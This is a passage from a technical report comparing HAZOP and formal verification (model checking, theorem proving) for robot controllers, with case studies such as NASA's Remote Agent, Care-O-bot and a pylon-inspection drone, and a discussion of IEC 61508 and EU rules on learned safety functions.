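The repaired cart shows why a model of motion is needed. Suppose a person steps out just under 0.5 m ahead while the cart is driving at 1.0 m/s. In the model, the controller commands a stop whether or not the message arrives, so the rule holds.

In the corridor, the cart may need one control step to take a new reading and another to work out the command and send it to the brakes. It travels 0.2 m in those 0.2 s and would need another 0.5 m to brake. It has less than 0.5 m in total, so it hits the person at about 0.6 m/s. The search has no error, but the model omits the cart's momentum and the delay before it brakes, and "stopped" in the rule means a commanded speed of 0.

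The engineers could divide distance and speed into smaller ranges and check a larger model. A theorem prover offers another way, since it works with formulas about real numbers and doesn't have to list states. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used one called KeYmaera to prove when a wheeled robot can safely keep driving. Let *d* be the gap to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *b* the deceleration of the brakes and *ε* the longest time the robot may take to react. For an obstacle that stands still and a robot that is not accelerating, the condition is:

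d > v²/2b + εv

For the cart, this is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 m. The proof rests on a weaker condition, d > v²/2b, which says that the robot can still stop in time. On a straight line, the argument goes as follows:

1. At the start, the robot is standing still some distance from the obstacle. Then v²/2b is 0 and *d* is greater than 0, so the weaker condition holds.
2. If the robot drives on, it covers at most εv before it can react again. It had more than v²/2b + εv, so it still has more than v²/2b.
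3. If the robot brakes, the gap shrinks at the rate *v*. Its speed falls at the rate *b*, so the braking distance v²/2b also shrinks at the rate *v*. The gap therefore stays larger than the braking distance.
4. The weaker condition thus always holds. Since v²/2b is never negative, the gap is always greater than 0 and the robot never touches the obstacle.

This covers every speed, brake and reaction time at once, whereas a model checker would usually need specific values. Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions that handle robots that accelerate and follow curves, along with several other complications. The table applies some of their formulas to the cart at a steady 1.0 m/s with a reaction time of 0.2 s.

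| What the cart must allow for | Gap it needs |
|---|---|
| A person who stands still | 0.7 m |
| A person who stands still, with brakes at half strength | 1.2 m |
| A person who walks towards it at 1 m/s | 1.9 m |
| A porter who pushes a bed towards it at 1 m/s, takes 0.5 s to react and also needs room to brake at 1 m/s² | 2.9 m |

In the third row, the proof guarantees only that the cart stops before any contact. The person could still walk into it. The fourth row adds enough space for the porter to stop too, which brings the distance to 2.9 m, more than the 2 m at which the cart begins to slow down. Even in Slow mode, at 0.3 m/s, the cart needs about 0.6 m to stop before someone walking towards it reaches it, but it doesn't command a stop until the gap is under 0.5 m. The contact would be gentle, with the cart still moving at about 0.1 m/s.

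Engineers can also use the formulas in the design. If a person might step out 0.5 m ahead of the cart and then stand still, the formulas give a maximum speed of about 0.8 m/s past doorways.

Theorem proving usually takes more expertise than model checking. A person or program has to find a condition like d > v²/2b that every step preserves. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes how the successor program, KeYmaera X, can search for such conditions and reduce a proof to arithmetic questions. In theory, an algorithm can settle all these questions, but the time needed can grow so fast that a person has to guide the proof. A failed proof is also less informative than a counterexample, because it may mean that the robot is unsafe or only that nobody has found the right condition yet.

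### When a proof applies to the robot

A theorem prover also reasons about a model. Platzer points out that taking a verified model of a bouncing ball, renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving it again would not make any car safer. A proof applies to the real cart only if several conditions hold, and each can fail in a different way.

| Condition | How it could fail on the cart |
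|---|---|
| The model includes everything that the cart, sensor and corridor can do | A reading arrives 0.3 s late with its flag still fresh |
| The terms in the rule mean what people take them to mean | The command is 0, but the wheels are still turning |
| The code behaves like the model | The model checks the flag in every mode, but the code forgets it in Slow |
| The measured values remain correct | A wet floor halves the braking |
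| The checking program works correctly | A bug makes the search skip some states |

The first condition allows the model to include too much. A model in which people jump in and out of the corridor ten times a second is unrealistic, but a rule that holds for them also holds for ordinary people. Leaving something out is more dangerous. If the engineers added late readings to the cart's model, the rule G(truly blocked → stopped) would fail, and a controller that relied on this sensor could satisfy it only by never moving the cart. The team would have to replace the rule with one that allows for the delay, and compensate with a lower speed or a larger gap.

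For the third condition, engineers can avoid writing the model and the code separately. Foughali and colleagues generate their model automatically from the same specification that produces the robot's software, and the Java code that Scherer and colleagues checked can run unchanged on the robot's processor. Foughali and colleagues' specification also includes the longest time each piece of code can take, so a proof about deadlines depends on someone having supplied correct times. In his part of the Turing Award paper, Sifakis writes that engineers at the time could generate exact models of pure hardware fairly easily, but did not know how to do so at the same level of detail for hardware and software together.

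The fifth condition is the easiest to satisfy. All of KeYmaera X's proofs pass through a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code, so a mistake elsewhere in the program may prevent a proof but can't produce a false one. However, the core relies on other programs for arithmetic, and users must either trust those programs or have them produce evidence that can be checked separately.

No proof can establish the first and fourth conditions, because they concern the hospital and the actual cart. Mitsch and colleagues say that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic. Engineers can measure the brakes and the delays beforehand and, while the cart is driving, have a program compare its movements with the model. If the cart slowed by only 0.5 m/s every second on a wet floor, the program could detect the mismatch the first time the cart braked.

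## What model checking has found in robots

The clearest evidence that model checking finds errors other methods miss comes from the Remote Agent, a controller that took charge of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. One part of it made plans, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked parts of the Executive in 1997 and again after a problem in flight.

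### Five errors in the Remote Agent

If a task in the Executive needs a camera to stay on, it records this in a lock table so that no other task can turn the camera off. If the camera goes off anyway, a background program called the daemon should detect this and make sure that every task relying on the camera stops. The daemon sleeps until something changes. A counter goes up with each change, so the daemon can check whether it missed any while it was busy.

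The researchers translated this part of the Executive by hand into the language of SPIN, a model checker. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to 500 and included only a few tasks and locks. They then checked two rules: a task must release all its locks before it ends, and if something that tasks rely on breaks, those tasks must eventually stop. Depending on the version of the model, SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took 0.5 to 20 seconds. The checks revealed one violation of the first rule, three of the second, and a piece of code that ran twice for no reason.

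One of the violations of the second rule happens like this:

| Step | Daemon | Rest of the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the lock table and finds nothing wrong | |
| 2 | Sees that the counter has not changed and decides to sleep | |
| 3 | | The camera goes off, and the counter goes up |
| 4 | Goes to sleep | |

The daemon has already checked the counter, so it sleeps and does not respond to the failure. The researchers suggested making steps 2 and 4 indivisible, so that nothing could happen between them. The first rule was violated when the daemon interrupted a task as it was releasing a lock, and the task ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the code except the release itself against such interruptions.

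The Executive's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors any other way. Testing found many more faults in the Remote Agent, between 100 and 200 in 18 months. But the rule violations all depended on tasks running in an unlucky order, and a tester can't control the exact order, while a model checker tries every order the model allows.

The search took seconds, but building the model took 12 person-weeks. The researchers simplified the code without proving that the simpler version kept all the errors, so they may have missed some. Every error they found in the model was also in the real code.

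### The same mistake in flight

The Remote Agent took control of the probe on a Monday morning. By seven the next morning it had achieved 70 per cent of its objectives, but then the Executive stopped responding. Two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One had checked a counter, found no change, and started waiting just after the signal it needed had arrived. This was the same mistake as in the daemon, in another part of the code, and more than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed it.

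The flight team found the cause that afternoon and completed the remaining objectives on Friday. Havelund's group then tested whether model checking could have caught the error. They knew only that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others modelled these in Java without knowing where the suspected error was. By Sunday morning, they had found the deadlock with their model checker.

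This is weaker evidence than the 1997 result. People in both groups noticed the resemblance to the daemon's code, so they knew where to look, and the model checker confirmed their suspicion. They were also working with a small piece of code rather than the whole Executive.

The programmers wrote the faulty code after the earlier check had ended, so the check had not wrongly passed it. The check had in any case been a trial of the technology. A proof about one version of a program does not cover code added later, even when the new code repeats a known mistake.

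Because translation had taken 12 weeks, the group developed Java PathFinder to turn Java programs into SPIN models automatically. They used it for the weekend experiment. The version that Scherer and colleagues extended for their line-following robot can also detect ordinary programming errors, such as using an object that doesn't exist.

### Promises that a home robot can't keep

Care-O-bot is a mobile robot with an arm and a tray, and the University of Hertfordshire tested it as a kind of butler in a suburban house full of sensors. It chooses what to do from 31 behaviours, each with a priority and a flag that says whether a more urgent behaviour can interrupt it. Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, translated these rules by hand for the model checker NuSMV. The model has 130,593 reachable states. Three of the seven properties they checked were:

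| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the robot hasn't told the user, it eventually goes to the living room and says so | False | 11.1 s |
| The same, but only once the robot has selected this behaviour | True | 12.3 s |
| If the user sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | False | 7.7 s |

The researchers had predicted all three results. The first property fails because answering the doorbell has a higher priority than dealing with the fridge. In the model, any sensor can change at any step, so the doorbell can ring every time the robot is about to do so. No real visitor would ring that often, but an ordinary one could still delay the warning. The third property fails for a similar reason, and also because the robot can break off its trip to the kitchen for something more urgent.

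These failures, which are not programming errors, show that the robot's designers can honestly promise a user less than someone might assume from reading each rule on its own.

NuSMV can prove that the robot follows the priorities it has been given. The open-fridge warning has priority 60, while the reminder to take medicine at five o'clock has priority 50 and can be interrupted. A HAZOP team, not the model checker, would have to judge whether the warning should come before the reminder.

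An earlier model of the same robot had produced different results. In that model, a simulated person was the only source of unpredictability and did one thing at a time, and the doorbell never rang, so only one behaviour could be triggered at any moment. The model also left out priorities and interruptions. Dixon and colleagues could not prove any of the earlier model's proven properties in the new one. Both sets of results may be correct, because each applies only to its own model, but a user could not have relied on the earlier proofs once a visitor rang the doorbell.

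In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2015), Webster, Dixon and colleagues tried to make the simulated person more realistic in three stages. They first replayed a log of what a person had done in real experiments in the house, which was realistic but covered only one course of events. They then let the simulated person do the logged activities unpredictably, and finally let activities overlap, because people do watch television while they eat. They checked the same four properties at each stage.

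Some simplifications affect the robot itself. The NuSMV model leaves out delays of a minute or less, although the real robot waits until the fridge has been open for 30 seconds. It also treats "move to the living room" as a step that always succeeds. The model does not include the navigation software, which has to handle obstacles such as a chair in the robot's way.

### A drone and its assumptions

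Dinh and Holvoet, in *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, checked the decisions of a drone that inspects pylons. Its controller repeatedly updates 16 variables, such as the state of the battery and the radio link, and uses them to choose among 17 actions. The variables have 221,184 possible combinations. The controller had to satisfy four requirements:

- The drone lands only in predefined landing zones.
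- It never flies without permission.
- It notifies the operator about a low battery, a blocked path, a poor radio link or a failed obstacle detector.
- In normal circumstances, it eventually completes the inspection.

No controller could meet all of these in every situation. A drone can't notify anyone over a dead radio link, for example. The researchers therefore started without any assumptions. Each time the model checker found a counterexample, they added an assumption that ruled it out, until the property held. The assumptions include that the drone starts in a landing zone, the radio link may be poor but never fails completely, and nobody withdraws permission after giving it.

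This gives engineers a list of the conditions under which the proofs apply. As with the cart's data link, somebody still has to judge whether each assumption is reasonable. A HAZOP team could start from the list. For example, "No, radio link" is an obvious deviation for a drone, and the proof of notification doesn't cover it.

The researchers also compared five model checkers, giving each 20 minutes per property. NuSMV, which works with symbolic sets of states, proved every property in less than 0.6 seconds. A bounded search with Alloy took one to four seconds for each of the four cases and found no counterexample of up to 50 steps. The other three, including SPIN, list states one by one and could not prove any property of the full controller.

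The number of states alone is a poor guide to how hard a controller will be to check. SPIN handled 200,000 states in the Remote Agent but failed here, and the number of transitions probably explains much of the difference. Before any assumptions restrict it, the drone's model can go from any combination of values to any other, which gives about 49 billion possible transitions. Each state in the cart's model, by comparison, has at most 36 successors.

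The drone's controller has run on a real aircraft, but the proofs assume that all 16 variables are always correct. They do not cover a drone that is recorded as landed while it is still in the air. Dinh and Holvoet suggest adding "unknown" as a possible value, which helps only if the drone can detect when a value is unknown, as the cart can from its freshness flag.

### Checking the software underneath

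The drone and Care-O-bot studies concern decisions about what to do next. Foughali and colleagues modelled the software that carries out such decisions on Mana, a wheeled robot at LAAS. One module drives the wheels and tracks the robot's position, a second operates a laser scanner, a third builds a map, and a fourth plans the route. The first three run their tasks every 50 ms, and the planner runs every 500 ms. The planner can take 200 ms to compute a new speed, during which the other modules' tasks should each run four times. It therefore works on copies of the map and position so that it doesn't lock the originals while other modules need them.

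The model can show whether a task might miss a deadline. According to Miyazawa and colleagues, who developed a rival approach, such checks cover scheduling but not yet the robot's behavior. For example, a planner that always sent the wrong speed on time could pass them.

In Miyazawa and colleagues' example of the robot that detects dangerous gas, a counterexample revealed an incomplete design. The model checker found that the robot was not deterministic. After the same green light and gas reading, it could either accept or refuse to turn the light green again. The researchers had left the gas detection algorithm unspecified, and the messages between the robot's two processors were invisible from outside. They did not consider the nondeterminism an error, since a design can leave such choices open, but a programmer will eventually have to make them.

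Behaviour trees arrange a robot's conditions and actions in a hierarchy that the robot evaluates repeatedly. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) describes a tool that turns any behaviour tree into a formal model. Engineers can check this model beforehand, then connect it to the robot's real sensors and actions and run it. This removes the need for a separate model and avoids the hand translation that took so long for the Remote Agent.

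### How often researchers use it

Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, counted the formal methods used in research on autonomous robots from 2007 to 2024. Their search of IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar returned 20,764 results. They narrowed these to 428 papers by title, abstract and keywords, then to 181 by closer reading. A paper could count under more than one method.

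| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| A combination of different methods | 31 |
| Runtime verification (checking rules while the robot runs) | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Automatic generation of plans from a specification | 17 |
| Automatic generation of controllers from a specification | 15 |
| Formal specification alone | 6 |

Model checking appears in 72 per cent of the papers. Combined methods account for 17 per cent, up from 13 per cent in the earlier survey by Luckcuck and colleagues. Azaiez and colleagues warn that the two surveys are hard to compare because they used different search terms and sources, so the rise may mean little.

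The search terms also included model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which would have brought in more papers about these three methods. Springer's database was not searched directly, though Springer publishes the proceedings of many formal methods conferences. Model checking leads by such a wide margin that it would probably still come first in a fairer search, but its share could change considerably.

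Another 31 papers, some of which may also combine methods, applied a formal method to at least one component based on machine learning or a similar technique. The number per year has been rising since 2018, but the highest was only six, in 2024. The mix of methods was much the same as for other robots, except that researchers generated controllers from specifications more often.

These figures measure what researchers choose to write about. Each paper counts the same whether the model checker found a dangerous error, confirmed what everyone expected, or ran on a made-up example. The survey also cannot show how often model checking succeeds, because researchers have little reason to publish an attempt that ran out of memory.

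The count does not show how widely industry uses model checking. In *Verification for space robotics*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues call the lack of adoption by robot developers the most obvious limitation of formal methods. Developers often see these methods as difficult and as an extra step in an already complicated process. There are some exceptions in spaceflight. *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), which applies SPIN to drone software, notes that engineers have also used SPIN to correct critical software designs for the Mars Science Laboratory mission.

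### What the successful cases share

In the Remote Agent, Care-O-bot and the drone, the researchers checked logic with a limited number of values, such as whether a lock is on or a behaviour is running. Each piece was simple enough to understand by itself, but the combinations caused problems, such as a signal that arrives between two instructions or a doorbell that rings while the fridge is open. People are bad at imagining all of these combinations, and testers can't easily produce them on demand.

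The researchers also had access to the rules or code and knew which details they could leave out. Choosing those details took judgement, and for the Remote Agent it took far longer than the search. Automatic translation has reduced this work, but only when engineers write the software in a suitable language from the start.

Most of what these studies left out lies outside the decision logic. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) notes that most formal verification of robots focuses on the robot and its internal structure. Two partial exceptions are the simulated people in Webster and colleagues' house and the assumptions about the drone's operator and radio link.

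Cardoso and colleagues illustrate the same division with a simple planetary rover made of four components. They judged which kinds of verification could apply to each:

| Component | Testing | Simulation | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Yes | No | No |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program that chooses a plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware interface | Yes | Yes | No |

Nine of the twelve entries are "yes", which the researchers convert into a confidence score of 75 per cent. The score is hard to interpret because it counts the methods engineers could apply, not what those methods find. It also gives every component the same weight. If the vision system fails to detect a boulder, the planner can send the rover into it without breaking any rule proved about the planner.

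## Which controllers the two methods suit

Whether HAZOP or model checking can give a reliable answer about a controller depends on five conditions:

1. Every part has a stated design intent.
2. The decision logic has few enough states to search, or engineers can merge states without hiding a violation.
3. The surroundings can be bounded, which means that people can list the kinds of things the robot may meet.
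4. Someone can write the safety rules exactly.
5. The software stays as analysed, or the analysts go through it again after each change.

| Condition | HAZOP | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Stated design intent | Needs it, because the team can't otherwise recognise a deviation | Needs it only as a source of rules |
| Small state space | Doesn't need it, though more parts take more meetings | Needs it, or the search runs out of time or memory |
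| Bounded surroundings | Needs it | Needs it, because the model must allow everything that can really happen |
| Exact rules | Doesn't need them, since people can discuss "too close" | Needs them |
| Unchanged or re-analysed software | Needs it | Needs it |

Meeting the third condition doesn't require anyone to predict what will happen. The cart's model lets the true gap take any value at every step, so it covers any visitor who walks down the corridor. Guiochet warns that HAZOP results become questionable when the boundary of the study is vast or badly defined. The boundary is fairly clear for a cart in a hospital corridor, but not for a robot that has to work anywhere people live.

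The fifth condition takes much more work to meet with HAZOP than with model checking. If a program generates the model from the code, engineers can rerun a model checker after every update. A HAZOP team of six can't meet every fortnight to repeat a whole study, so it will usually review only what changed and may miss effects on unchanged parts.

### Short programs and small cores

The length of a program is a poor guide to whether it meets the second condition. Suppose a line follower measures how far it has drifted from the line every 0.1 s, on a scale from −1 to 1, and calculates its steering like this:

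steering = 2 × drift + 0.1 × (sum of all past drifts)

This takes two lines of code, but the sum depends on every drift reading since someone switched the robot on. If a child picks the robot up and the sensor reads a drift of 1 for a minute, the sum grows by 600. When the child puts the robot down, the second term is 60 and the first is at most 2, so the robot swerves hard and keeps turning. The sum alone has over four billion possible values if it is stored in 32 bits.

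Neural networks are an extreme case. A loop that multiplies inputs by stored numbers may need only a dozen lines of code, whether it uses a hundred numbers or a billion. Its behaviour depends on those numbers, which are learned in training rather than written by a programmer.

A large program can also have a small part that matters for safety. An arm that stacks boxes on pallets inside a fence may run hundreds of thousands of lines of code to plan its movements, but the people outside are safe if the motors lose power whenever the gate opens. The gate switch, emergency button, reset button and motor power each have two states, which gives only 16 combinations.

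Checking these 16 combinations is enough only if the rest of the program can't interfere with the gate logic. In a template for assessors of software under IEC 61508, the 61508 Association (2023) asks for a clear distinction between safety and non-safety functions, and for evidence that they don't interfere. If the path planner could overwrite the memory that holds the gate signal, a proof about the gate logic would depend on the path planner too.

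### Seven controllers

| Controller | Suitable methods | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom line follower | A short HAZOP and testing | It has few parts, and a collision does little harm |
| Fenced palletising arm | HAZOP of the whole enclosure, model checking of the gate and restart logic | The fence bounds the surroundings, and the safety core is small |
| Hospital supply cart | HAZOP, model checking and braking trials | It can meet all five conditions, but people step in front of it |
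| Collaborative arm with speed and force limits | HAZOP-UML, model checking of the modes, measurements of contact force | The logic is small, but the force depends on what the arm hits |
| Walking aid that learns a user profile | HAZOP-UML, model checking over every permitted profile | Its behaviour changes after the analysis, but within fixed limits |
| Rover with an automated planner | HAZOP of its tasks, model checking of the program that carries out plans, a check of each plan | The possible plans are too numerous to search, but each one is short |
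| Household robot that takes spoken requests | HAZOP and an environmental survey for its body and basic functions, model checking of its stop logic | Neither method covers how it chooses its actions |

The line follower's place in the table depends on its weight as well as its software. A 0.5 kg toy moving at 0.5 m/s has about 0.06 J of kinetic energy. A 300 kg factory tug running the same program at 1 m/s would have 150 J, and could break someone's leg if it swerved. The tug therefore needs a more thorough analysis, even though the code is identical.

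#### The palletising arm

A model checker can quickly prove that the arm never has power while the gate is open, and that power returns only after someone presses reset with the gate closed. Neither rule protects a cleaner who is inside when a colleague shuts the gate and presses reset. A HAZOP team could find this hazard by applying the guide word "as well as" to "gate closed", which would lead them to consider a closed gate with somebody still inside. One remedy is to put the reset button where the person pressing it can see the whole enclosure.

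#### The supply cart

The cart also benefits from simulated trials, because its model leaves out most of the geometry. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) studied a similar robot that delivers parts in a car factory. Ceiling cameras track the robot and the workers, and laser scanners stop the robot if something enters the fields around it. The researchers connected the robot's real control code to a simulator, where a learning algorithm controlled a simulated worker and received rewards for dangerous encounters.

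The simulated worker learned to cause a collision by walking into a gap between the scanner fields. A model that classes distance only as clear, near or blocked can't represent such a gap. A HAZOP team might find it by applying the guide word "Part of" to the scanner's coverage, but only if someone had a drawing of the fields.

The better of two versions of the algorithm caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons. With the scanners on, neither version found more than eight of the researchers' nine types of collision from any one starting position. Some types may be impossible from some positions, but the simulation can't show whether they are.

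#### The collaborative arm

An arm that works beside people without a fence relies on limits to its speed and force. A rule such as "the contact force never exceeds 150 N" is exact, but the controller's variables may not include the force until contact has happened. If the contact is modelled simply as a spring, the peak force is *v*√(*mk*), where *v* is the speed, *m* the moving mass and *k* the stiffness of whatever the arm hits. At 0.25 m/s with a moving mass of 4 kg, the peak force is 100 N for a stiffness of 40,000 N/m and 200 N for 160,000 N/m.

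A robot arm can move at a speed that is acceptable if it hits one part of the body but too high if it hits another. Engineers can use a model checker to show that the arm always applies the right speed limit in each mode, but someone still has to work out that limit and measure the forces on the real arm. They also have to repeat the analysis for each new tool, because a force that is harmless with a padded gripper could cause serious injury with a blade.

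#### The walking aid

Guiochet's robot MIRAS learns a profile of its user. This appears to break the fifth condition, because the robot changes with every patient, but engineers can restore the condition by treating the profile as an input with fixed limits. For example, if the robot learns a lifting speed from 2 to 10 cm/s and a handle height from 70 to 110 cm, both in whole numbers, there are 9 × 41 = 369 possible profiles. A model checker can cover all of them before the first patient uses the robot.

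That works for settings whose whole range is safe. But a lifting speed of 10 cm/s may suit one patient and make another fall, and checking the speed against a limit would not show which patient is using the robot. The HAZOP team therefore needs to ask how a profile could be wrong for its user. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, suggests extra prompts for learned components, such as "inaccurate prediction" and "distribution shift", and recommends adding a data scientist to the team. In a distribution shift, the conditions of use no longer match the data the system learned from. For example, MIRAS might still use a profile it learned in the week after a patient's hip operation, when she could put hardly any weight on one leg.

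#### The rover and the household robot

A rover that chooses among 20 actions has about 10²⁶ possible plans of 20 steps, too many to check individually. Instead, a separate program can check each plan for violations before the rover carries it out. Model checking is still useful for the program that carries out plans, as it was for the Remote Agent. Neither check covers mistakes in the rover's vision.

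The household robot falls short on nearly every condition. A HAZOP team can't tell from the request "Tidy the kitchen" which deviations would matter, and a home can contain almost anything. The rule "do nothing dangerous with a knife" is reasonable but far from exact. The manufacturer may also update the language model every few months. Both methods still suit the parts that don't depend on the request, such as the brakes and the stop button.

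### When model checking repays its cost

HAZOP with testing is enough when people can try every mode by hand, events rarely overlap, and a mistake does little harm. It may also be enough when something other than software prevents the harm, such as a gate switch that cuts the power directly. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508's software part, excludes low-complexity safety systems. Broadly, these are systems in which engineers can completely determine how each component can fail and what happens when it does.

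CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used model checking on programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run much of its equipment. The rule in one set of CERN slides is to use formal methods when a failure would cost more than the methods do. This is sensible, but engineers seldom know either cost in advance, so they have to rely on other signs.

One sign that a controller suits model checking is a requirement that is easy to write and hard to test. A 2014 CERN presentation gives the example that if one output is true, another must be false. Testers can try only some of the input combinations that might turn both on.

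Another sign is that the program has many settings. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, by Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, describes a safety program for one of CERN's accelerators, whose configuration often changes to suit new experiments. The safety properties must hold in every configuration. If such a program had 20 yes-or-no settings, it would have more than a million configurations, and a test team would probably try a few dozen.

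Companies without the necessary expertise can bring in specialists. In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025), a case study involving CERN and the German research centre GSI, the people who verify a program are independent of its developers, which also helps to meet the requirement for independence in safety standards. But the service is not yet routine. *A Survey of Static Formal Methods for Building Dependable Industrial Automation Systems* (2021) found that most published methods were at technology readiness levels 3 to 5, on a scale where 9 means proven in normal use.

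For the cart, the extra work would be small, because the team has already written the worksheet and the model has only 540 states. The team can also use each method to check the results of the other. A HAZOP worksheet might list "the controller stops the cart" as a safeguard in a dozen rows, and the team usually takes this on trust. If a model checker finds a trace in which the cart doesn't stop, the team has to reopen all twelve rows. As with the drone, the team can use the assumptions behind a proof to find new deviations, such as "No, fresh reading after a restart".

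### What IEC 61508 asks

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and voting on its software part closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

The 2010 edition grades techniques by safety integrity level (SIL). IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024) explains that the edition's term "formal methods" covers any mathematical or logical technique for specifying, designing, assessing or verifying software, so model checking is only one option. Semi-formal methods include state diagrams whose symbols have a precise meaning.

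| SIL | Methods for specification and design | Artificial intelligence for correcting faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Semi-formal or formal methods recommended | Neither recommended nor advised against |
| 2 | Semi-formal or formal methods recommended | Advised against |
| 3 | Assessors look for semi-formal methods or specification tools | Advised against |
| 4 | Assessors look for a formal specification | Advised against |

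IEC 61508 recommends formal methods but does not require them. A manufacturer can choose other techniques but has to justify the choice to an assessor. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) reports that major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods compulsory at SIL 4. Britain's Ministry of Defence was stricter in the 1990s, when its standard for safety-critical software required both formal specification and formal verification.

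Testing alone could hardly justify SIL 4. For a function that runs continuously, the allowed rate of dangerous failures is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour. By a common statistical rule, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting that limit. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the same figure. A single cart would need more than 34,000 years to run that long. But safety functions on robots usually need a level closer to SIL 2, where the standard gives little reason to use a model checker. Most robot makers will have to decide whether to use one based on its cost and the harm a failure could cause.

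IEC's 2024 specification states that software can still fail while running even if its developers used every technique recommended in 2010. Mathematical techniques can rule out many of these failures, such as a division by zero that crashes the controller. The third edition refers to that specification, clarifies the requirements for formal methods and adds requirements for regression testing, in which developers repeat earlier tests after a change. This supports the fifth condition.

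### Artificial intelligence in safety functions

Readers of the 2010 edition disagree about what its entry on artificial intelligence covers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets it as advice against using any AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI could make software less predictable and harder to understand and test. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* interprets it as covering only AI that repairs or rearranges a control system after a fault, not a learned function that is part of the control system from the start.

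The narrower reading fits the wording better, and Guiochet describes the entry the same way. That reading doesn't help manufacturers much, though, because a neural network that decides when the cart should stop is just as hard to predict and test as one that corrects faults, so an assessor would have the same objections. According to IET's guidance, current practice under IEC 61508 doesn't allow AI components to directly implement safety functions.

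The next edition deals with AI more explicitly by sorting software into three technology classes, taken from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of January 2024. Roughly, existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet has adequate methods for class III. A companion BSI draft applies to class I, and to class II if developers also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was planned for publication in 2026 according to IET's guidance.

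The technical report also distinguishes three uses of AI, which pose different problems for the cart. A neural network could decide whether the way is clear, which would make it part of the safety function. It could steer the cart while a conventional scanner and brake prevent collisions. Or engineers could use a language model to draft the cart's temporal logic formulas, and a mistake might end up in the rules. The second use is the easiest to justify with existing methods, because the safety function contains no AI.

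### Robot standards and the EU Machinery Regulation

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its 2025 edition incorporates guidance that ISO had published separately on arms that share a workspace with people, including limits on contact force and pressure. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as those that do tasks in the home. Guiochet found that ISO 13482 and the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 gave general advice on risk management and design but no specific guidance on risk analysis techniques. A manufacturer could therefore choose HAZOP-UML, STPA or something simpler. He also notes that a robot such as MIRAS counts as a medical device, and there was no standard specifically for medical robots when he wrote.

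The EU Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023 to apply from January 2027, has specific rules for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An independent body must assess them before the product goes on sale, and the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour over its lifetime. Following IEC 61508 may help provide the evidence, but *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard was not then a harmonised European standard, the kind that lets a manufacturer presume its product meets the corresponding legal requirements.

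Whether the special rules apply depends on what the machine learns to do. A cart that learned how early to brake for pedestrians would probably need the independent assessment. A cart that only learned which corridors are quiet after lunch probably would not, as long as its automatic stop worked the same way in every corridor.

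## Why large behavioural repertoires strain both methods

A household robot that takes spoken requests differs from the hospital cart in two ways. It can do far more things, and nobody wrote the rules by which it does them. Both differences make HAZOP and model checking harder to apply, but for different reasons. The argument that the two methods are insufficient for such robots has five premises:

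1. HAZOP needs a design intent for each part, and the inner parts of a trained neural network have none.
2. The number of deviations grows with the number of tasks and settings.
3. Camera images and network weights do not reduce to a small model that is still faithful to the robot.
4. Rules such as "do not hand a child something dangerous" resist exact statement.
5. Retraining can change a robot's behaviour everywhere at once.

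Some of these are much stronger than others, and not all of them have to do with learning.

### A controller that takes pictures and words

The American start-up Physical Intelligence presented a robot controller called π0.7 in April 2026. It is a vision-language-action model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a model that takes images and instructions in ordinary language and returns motor commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network takes current and recent images from several cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a text prompt, and outputs a short series of movements.

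Besides the task, the prompt can set a speed, ask for a quality score from 1 to 5, and include pictures of how the scene should look a moment later. A second network, built from an image generator with 14 billion parameters, produces these pictures. A third can break "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". A mistake by any of the three networks can therefore affect what the arm does.

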